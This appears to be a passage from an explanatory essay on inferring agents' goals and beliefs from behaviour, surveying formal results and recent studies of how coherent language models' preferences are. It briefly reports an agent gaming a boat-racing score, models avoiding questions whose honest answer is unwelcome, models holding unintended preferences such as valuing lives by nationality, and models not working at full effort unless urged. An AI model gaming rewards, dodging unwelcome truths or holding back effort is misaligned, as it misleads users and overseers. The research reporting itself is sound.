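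*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't determine an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know whether a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

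### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* scores every action in every situation. A planner *p* turns reward functions into policies, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the robot can take the loop (A) or the corridor (B), and it takes A. At least three pairs explain this.

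| Robot | Value of A | Value of B | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the values are |

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the given policy.

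Suppose the robot in the small example values either A or B, and its planner takes the better option, the worse option, always A or always B. That makes eight pairs of goal and planner, and four of them lead the robot to choose A. The robot values A in two of those four and B in the other two. An observer who initially considered all eight pairs equally likely therefore learns nothing about the goal from seeing the robot choose A.

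The general formula shows what is missing:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

To work out how strongly a policy supports a goal, the observer needs *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. If the observer gives 90% to "takes the better option" and 10% to "takes the worse option", the robot's choice implies a 90% probability that the robot values A, but this figure only repeats the observer's starting assumption.

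This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper has to choose A or B for the agent without knowing which one the agent's goal favours, and a wrong choice loses 1 point. A helper that picks A may lose 1 point, while one that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average whichever goal is right. No method does better than the coin in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, there is some goal under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

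### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help to identify its goals.

Any explanation of a policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent explanation is that program plus an instruction to ignore the goal. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long and converting between a policy and an explanation takes 50 bits. Every explanation then needs at least 9,950 bits and the indifferent one needs at most 10,050, so no explanation can be more than 100 bits shorter than the indifferent one. An explanation that gives the agent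 a point for whatever it does, as in Shah's argument, is about as short.

Reversing both parts of an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Suppose the robot's program scores each route by its travel time and takes the route with the lowest score. We can read the score as a penalty, in which case the robot is rational and wants short trips, or as a reward, in which case it wants long trips and is as bad as possible at getting them. The two explanations have the same length because they describe the same program.

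Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the silly ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, and none of this proves it. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price they would pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems smaller for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices and got different answers about what was rational, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

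The conjecture seems less convincing for a robot that runs a short search with a short goal, because the sensible explanation may be among the shortest. But the indifferent explanation can include the same search, treated as a fixed habit, and the reversed explanation is no longer than the sensible one, so simplicity still doesn't favour the right goal by a clear margin.

### Ways to recover the goal

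Watching the agent in more situations removes some ambiguity, but only if the observer already knows how good the agent is at getting what it wants. For example, a robot that takes a quick and scenic loop might want speed or scenery, and an observer with that knowledge could find out which by moving it to a building where the scenic route is slow. Without that knowledge, the observer can't distinguish the rational robot from the anti-rational robot with the reversed goal, because the two behave identically in every building.

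The second reply is to add assumptions about the planner. Many methods for inferring goals assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it usually picks good options and makes random mistakes, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. These methods fail when the mistakes aren't random. If the robot's clock runs fast in the corridor, the robot will take the loop every time, and the observer will conclude that it prefers the loop. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must do something similar, since they often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. The theorem applies to people as well, so they must share assumptions that they can't have learned from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions".

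A follower of Dennett can go further and say that rationality isn't an extra assumption, because the intentional stance begins by treating the system as rational. The anti-rational robot was therefore never a serious rival. On this view, it makes little sense to say that a robot wants the corridor if nothing it could ever do would bring it closer. This answers the extreme case well, but it is less convincing for the robot with the fast clock, which wants to be quick and makes a mistake. It also makes the judgement circular, because an observer who works out the goals by assuming that the robot is rational can't then use those goals to show that it is.

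An observer of an artificial agent can also ask what its designers wanted, but a trained system can pursue a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which didn't finish the course because it had found a way to score highly by crashing round in circles.

The last reply is to look at the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. We could tell which goal she has from how she decides. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when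 it is below one half, she wants to flatter him.

This helps only if the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean. Someone who opens up the delivery robot will find a number for each route, but can't tell from the number alone whether higher is better or worse. An engineer therefore has to use behaviour to interpret what is inside, as Friedman and Duede argue about probes.

### Comparing agents with devices

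An observer who can't identify a system's goal might still be able to find out whether it has one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn two of Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses. A device follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve some goal in its environment, with occasional mistakes. The observer lists possible devices and possible agents, works out how probable each list makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes's rule. If *M*<sub>*g*</sub> is the probability of the behaviour under the agent hypotheses and *M*<sub>*d*</sub> is its probability under the device hypotheses, and both start at even odds, then

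$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Suppose the robot makes 10 trips in one building and always takes the loop on the left, which is quicker. Under the device hypotheses, it turns left with some fixed but unknown probability in each building. Under the agent hypotheses, it wants either quick trips or slow ones and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the behaviour has a probability of 1/11 under both sets of hypotheses, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 50%. Now suppose the robot makes 10 more trips in a second building, where the quicker route is on the right, and takes it every time. The device hypotheses have a separate unknown probability for each building, so the probability of all 20 trips under them is 1/11², or 1/121. Under the agent hypotheses it is 1/21, because the same goal and mistake rate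 apply in both buildings. The probability that the robot is an agent rises to 85%, and with more buildings it soon approaches 100%.

The test in this example allows for a mistake rate of 100%, so the record fits a robot that wants slow trips and always errs exactly as well as one that wants quick trips and never errs. The observer can be nearly certain that the robot is an agent and have no idea which of the two goals it has. This exact tie occurs only when each choice has two options. With four directions to move in, there are several ways to be wrong, so steady success is better evidence of the goal.

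Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
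| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle in the third row counted as an agent even though it moved inefficiently, because its path was still much easier to explain by a goal than by reactions. The last verdict means little because the method has to choose one of the two hypotheses, and neither explained the random moves well.

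The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, it counted as a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but as an agent if they could switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. Anyone who shares List's worry that Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer will object to the formula for the same reason.

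### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two other objections in *Discovering Agents*. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, like the robot in a single building, a goal can't make the description much shorter. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks like an agent that is excellent at stopping water if we consider only what it does, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They therefore propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

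In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, it counts as an agent.

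Further experiments distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. The mouse also adapts if the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time. But if the experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

This is a better test than watching, because it can rule out the rock as an agent. The theorem about goals still applies, though. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents and their goals correctly, but the proof assumes that every agent chooses what is best for it. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst action for itself would change sides on exactly the same occasions as a mouse that liked cheese and chose the best. The experiments show that the mouse's behaviour depends on how it affects the cheese, but concluding that the mouse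 wants the cheese requires assuming that it is rational.

Surprisingly, the test also implies that a finished thermostat isn't an agent. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the trained policy is frozen and generally doesn't.

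It isn't always obvious what counts as frozen. A delivery robot whose program never changes could still time its own trips, detect that the corridor has become slow, and switch to the loop. It would pass because its program was written to respond to such evidence. A complete lookup table could pass in the same way.

The choice of variables also affects which agents a model contains. Some learning systems have an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model.

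### A score for goal-directedness

Agency may also come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The observer considers agents with that goal at every level of competence, each as random as its level allows, and picks the one that predicts the system best. For a single decision with *k* options, the score is

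$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, and π′ ranges over the model agents with utility function *U*. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a simpler mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and doesn't slip. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19.

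| Chance of going to the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues say this is appropriate for a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. They also suggest a simple change that would make the score negative for any system that does worse than random. This would distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, but only once somebody has decided that the goal is to get the cheese.

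If the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, the method searches a class of goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without going over a cliff. As they made the area larger, the best policy's score for its real goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest squares in the area, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did.

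As with Shah's utility function, the score means nothing if the class of goals is too broad. If a system's goals can be about its own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. But if the observer leaves out the system's real goal, the score can be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations a system spends its time in, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues think that studying a network's learned algorithms could have advantages over a purely behavioural measure, if it becomes feasible.

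### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from the inside. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and has to act on signals about it. They consider a machine that receives inputs, moves between internal states, and produces outputs that depend only on its current state. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, in the form of probabilities for the hidden facts. It has to meet two conditions:

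- When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes's rule gives from the old belief and that input.
- The machine's output must always be the best one for some goal, given its belief.

The robot with the door sensor can serve as an example. It started with a credence of 0.3 that the door was locked, and its sensor was right 90% of the time. Suppose its only memory is a counter *n* that starts at zero, goes up by one when the sensor reports "locked" and goes down by one when it reports "unlocked". The robot shows a red light if the counter is above zero and a green light otherwise. We can interpret the counter as the credence

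$$c(n) = \frac{0.3 \times 9^{n}}{0.3 \times 9^{n} + 0.7}$$

This gives 0.30, 0.79 and 0.97 for counts of 0, 1 and 2, as Bayes's rule requires. If the goal is to show red when the door is locked and green when it isn't, the robot always shows the better light. It therefore counts as an agent with beliefs and a goal, although it never calculates a probability.

The interpretation holds even if the sensor gives random readings or there is no door, because Biehl and Virgo require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. Whether an interpretation exists therefore depends only on the machine. Coherent belief revision sets the same standard, but Biehl and Virgo also assign the beliefs to particular physical states.

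Different combinations of beliefs and goals can fit the same consistent behaviour. We could also say that the robot began with a credence of 0.7 that the door was locked, believes that its sensor is wrong 90% of the time, and wants to show the wrong light. One report of "locked" then lowers its credence to 0.21, so it shows red to mislead people. Both stories fit every internal state and every output, and the robot is perfectly rational in both. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem came from not knowing how rational the agent was. Here we have assumed full rationality and a full view of the machine, and still can't tell an honest robot from a deceitful one, because we can offset a change in the goal we attribute to it by changing the beliefs we attribute to it.

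The definition is strict in other ways. The interpretation would fail for a counter that stopped at 5, because a sixth report of "locked" should raise the credence but couldn't. Biehl and Virgo leave out machines that only approximate Bayes's rule, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs. But the definition doesn't exclude Block's lookup table. If the machine's place in the table records every input so far, we can assign each place the belief that those inputs support. A definition that uses internal states can therefore still fail to satisfy someone who thinks that rationality requires reasoning.

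### What competence reveals about an agent's model of the world

Planning produces a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Other methods are used to infer the goal from the policy and the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover an agent's model of the world from its policy and goals.

Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

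- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what happens next don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

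A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The assumptions require the agent to be competent, but not to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or any other test of consistency.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone with access to the policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

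$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the corridor is clear with a probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% as successful as possible (δ = 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| At least 10% as successful as possible (δ = 0.9) | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have a fairly accurate model if it manages any reasonable share of very long goals.

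The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose an examiner tells the robot that it will enter the corridor 100 times, and that it must aim for either at most *r* clear runs or more than *r*, committing with its first move. A very competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 69 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 70, the examiner can infer from its choices alone that the corridor is clear about 70% of the time.

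The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, since it only needs to know which action is best right now. Agents also don't need to know about very rare events, which hardly affect their success. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption of competence.

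Real robots rarely see the full state of their surroundings, and many agents act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases and to agents competent at a narrower range of goals.

The theorem narrows the gap between the two views of rationality in one respect. If Richens and colleagues are right, any agent, whatever it is made of, needs information about how its world works to be generally competent over many steps. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because the world is its own best model. If the theorem holds, an agent that succeeds at many different goals in a real building would have to be right about the building, so its pattern of behaviour could reveal more about its beliefs than the honest and deceitful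 readings of the door robot suggest.

The theorem doesn't help with unknown goals, because the examiner sets the goals and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues them. It also shows only that the agent "contains" a model in the weak sense that the information is in its policy, the pattern of its responses. It doesn't show that some part of the agent stores a model and uses it to plan. The Othello researchers came closer to showing this when they changed a network's moves by editing its activations. A lookup table with the right entry for every goal and situation would meet all the theorem's conditions, so an examiner could recover a model of the building from it too, and Block's objection still stands.

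## How consistent the behaviour of language models is

An observer can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour only if the behaviour forms a stable pattern. If a delivery robot turned left or right depending on the font of its instructions, no goal would explain its route. Goldstein and Levinstein thought such instability was the biggest obstacle to crediting language models with desires. Researchers have now measured it in several ways, but have studied models' choices more than their beliefs.

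Consistency is harder to define for a language model than for a robot with a fixed program, because a model usually picks each word at random from a set of probabilities and can answer the same question differently each time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, borrow a theory that economists use for people who choose unpredictably. Suppose a model has to answer "A" or "B". Before it answers, it computes a score for each, *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, and its odds of choosing A are

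$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. If A's score is 2 higher than B's and the temperature is 1, the model chooses A 88% of the time. It chooses B the other 12% of the time, but this doesn't make it inconsistent, since the scores haven't changed. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each option's utility and choosing the option with the highest total.

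The equivalence holds for every language model that picks its words this way, even if its choices are foolish. Researchers can therefore treat the scores as utilities, but they still have to test whether the scores depend on the options themselves or on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first.

### From budgets to utility functions

Andrews reports an early test in which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. The efficiency index, which is 1 for choices that fit a single utility function, averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments.

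Each problem had only two goods, and there were fairly few budgets, so the test was easier than it could have been. According to Andrews, another researcher found in 2025 that models satisfied GARP much less well when the prompt gave them a specialised role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. An economist and a biotechnologist might well have different preferences, but each should still be consistent.

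In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about states of the world instead of goods. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which it preferred. They then gave each outcome a utility, so that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model was to choose the outcome with the higher one. The choices formed stable rankings, which were more coherent in larger models. Some of the preferences were unintended, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above those of others.

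In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated this procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

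Random answers can't produce such a result, so these models must have stable tendencies to prefer some descriptions to others. But the new choices in this test were between outcomes already in the ranking. A model with real preferences should also respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse.

### Making an option better

Suppose a model ranks a decent hospital for a town above a new stadium, and an excellent hospital above a decent one. It should then rank the excellent hospital above the stadium. If it chose the stadium instead, its preferences would be cyclic, like those of the job candidate with three contracts.

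Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" built from statements in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has seven versions of one statement, ordered from worst to best. A model compared every version with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>7</sub>, and the model passes if

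$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

Across 16 model versions, the pass rate averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions of a statement from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

The table shows pass rates for six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without letting them reason in writing before answering.

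| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped the three GPT-5.4 models a lot and two others slightly, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Size didn't have the effect Mazeika and colleagues reported, since the medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more coherent because developers train them to imitate larger ones, but they haven't tested this.

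These pass rates make the models look less consistent than they are, because a single small dip anywhere among the seven win rates counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had the same independent chance of a dip, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a dip at about 8% of the steps, and the pass rate of Opus 4.6 with reasoning to a dip at under 4%. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the best-fitting rising curve explained, on average, 93% of the variation in the win rates. Some of the dips may have occurred because a few neighbouring versions were too alike to tell apart.

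The test is also too easy in one way, because a flat line passes. If a model always answered "A", a statement would be chosen in half of its comparisons at every step, since the order is reversed half the time, and the model would get a perfect score without having any preferences. This matters for the highest scores in the table. Ajayi and colleagues describe the curves for Opus 4.6 as notably flat. With reasoning, Opus showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model, while GLM-4.5 Base, which had the worst pass rate, showed one in 87%. Opus may have passed so often partly because improving a statement rarely changed its choice.

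The models did best on statements about life and species and worst on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think this reflects disagreement in the text the models learned from. That is plausible, but the comparison uses few ladders. After removing faulty ones, they had only one for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

On Dennett's view, these results needn't rule out real preferences, because a real pattern can have exceptions as long as it still shortens the description of the model's behaviour. A rule that is right at 92% of the steps is useful for predicting what a model will say, but much less useful for guaranteeing that improving an offer will never make the model reject it.

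### Option order and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the way a choice is presented makes models inconsistent. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

All twelve models scored perfectly on a test of whether they preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They also had few cyclic preferences. They did much worse on two tests of whether they ignored irrelevant details. One test offered two identical portfolios, to see whether the model favoured a position. The other added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, and adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The table gives the scores of six of the models, where 1 is perfect.

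| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated alike | Worse third option ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Buchanan and Foster point out that a preference for one position does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It can matter when they are only similar, because the order can then determine which one the model usually chooses. Suppose a model scores portfolio X higher than portfolio Y by 1, but adds 2 to the score of whichever comes first. If X comes first, it leads by 3 and the model chooses it 95% of the time. If Y comes first, it leads by 1 and the model chooses it 73% of the time.

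Buchanan and Foster remove this bias by asking each question in both orders and taking half the difference between the first-placed option's two leads. In the example, the model's preference for X without the effect of position is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Most of their tests, including the one for cycles, use these corrected preferences. The scores in the "no cycles" column therefore describe preferences averaged over two questions, and the answer to a single question may still depend on the order.

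The effect of a third option is harder to excuse. Sen's guest had a reason to care how many apples were in the basket, but it's hard to see why a portfolio that nobody should buy would make one of the other two more attractive. Buchanan and Foster suspect that this fault and the position bias are closely related, but their scores give little support for that, since the correlation between the two across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 0.000 on identical options and 0.802 on the third option.

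Wording had a smaller effect. The third-option score of Qwen 3 (14B) was 0.32 with Buchanan and Foster's usual question, 0.45 with a compact table and 0.48 with a more neutral sentence. On the same three wordings, the smaller Qwen 3 (8B) had scores for cycles of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90.

The corrected preferences were regular enough for Buchanan and Foster to estimate how much each model dislikes risk. They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

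$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with values of β from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. At a β of 0.003, a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a utility of about 4.6, and one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has a utility of about 7, so the riskier portfolio is better. At a β of 0.011, the utilities are about 3.6 and −1, so the safer portfolio is better. Each model could be rational by the standard of consistent choice, but a user who lets a model invest for them gets that model's attitude to risk unless they specify their own.

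### Reasoning and mood

A model that reasons before it answers might be less influenced by irrelevant features. Tak and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned first. They consider models that don't reason unsuitable for economic decisions because such models often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

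They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. The model chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. With a neutral prompt, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the guaranteed sum. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even if the gamble was much better on average. When the prompt told it to be angry, it sometimes gambled even though the guaranteed sum was worth more.

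This may only mean that the model follows instructions. In an example from Tak and colleagues, the model works out that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. That is no more inconsistent than an actor playing a coward. But Tak and colleagues also induced fear by changing the model's internal activations directly, without mentioning fear in the prompt. This also made the model more cautious, though less drastically, and its choices still depended on how good the gamble was.

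Both methods lowered the model's scores on the axioms only modestly, so the frightened model still had fairly coherent preferences, though they differed from the neutral model's. Andrews would test each role separately, and by that rule neither version has to count as irrational. The rule doesn't settle which preferences belong to the model. To predict what the model will do, one also needs to know what mood the prompt will put it in.

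### Choosing a task and doing it

In all of these tests, the model only had to say what it preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on the task they had chosen. The models chose between questions to answer, between pieces of professional work, and between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The last experiment included tedious work, such as converting temperatures, and creative work, such as writing metaphors.

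With output length held equal between tedious and creative tasks, most models preferred the shorter version of a task more strongly when it was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The 20 models also agreed surprisingly often about which questions to answer. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid those that involved giving ethical judgements or recommending products. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. If a model was otherwise equally likely to choose either of two questions, an unwelcome honest answer to one would reduce the chance of the model choosing it from 50% to about 14%.

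Wang and colleagues found that more capable models chose more consistently. They measured how often a model's choices among three random questions formed a cycle, and the logarithm of this rate had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. Position bias explains part of this correlation. The questions were shown in random order, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose between them at random, and a quarter of all triplets would form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks. The latter could easily be due to chance.

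Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, since a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. These are the right figures for judging how coherent a model's choices are. They are less helpful for finding out whether more capable models have more definite preferences, because those models may just have less position bias.

The most striking preference was for "leisure" questions. To make these, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, and then used a language model to write questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly all the models preferred leisure questions to every type of question that people had asked. However, this preference may be partly for a familiar style, because the leisure questions were the only type in this comparison that a language model had written, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

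How the models used free time also depended on the setting. When asked to write an essay on anything, all 20 tended to write the same kind of reflection, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When they could use a web browser and run programs, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. An observer who had seen only the essays would have thought all of these models had much the same interests.

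The model has to do the task it chooses, so its choice is more than a survey answer. But it isn't clear that anything is at stake for the model, whereas a person who picks a dull job will be bored. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models experience anything, and they use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose. Their results support ascribing preferences in that sense quite well, particularly the ones that all 20 models share.

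### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same is true of the seven models whose rankings they had measured. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not told which outcome was attached to either entry, then judged which of the two was better.

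Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
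| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The result in the first row is close to chance, with an error range of 48.7% to 53.6%. A very small effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Models wrote essays that were about 17 words longer and argued in more depth when urged to do their best, but only 0.3 words longer when promised an outcome they ranked high.

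The models wrote better when asked to, so they weren't already doing their best. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference compared with promising nothing, so the outcomes weren't too trivial. A bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes also had no effect. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

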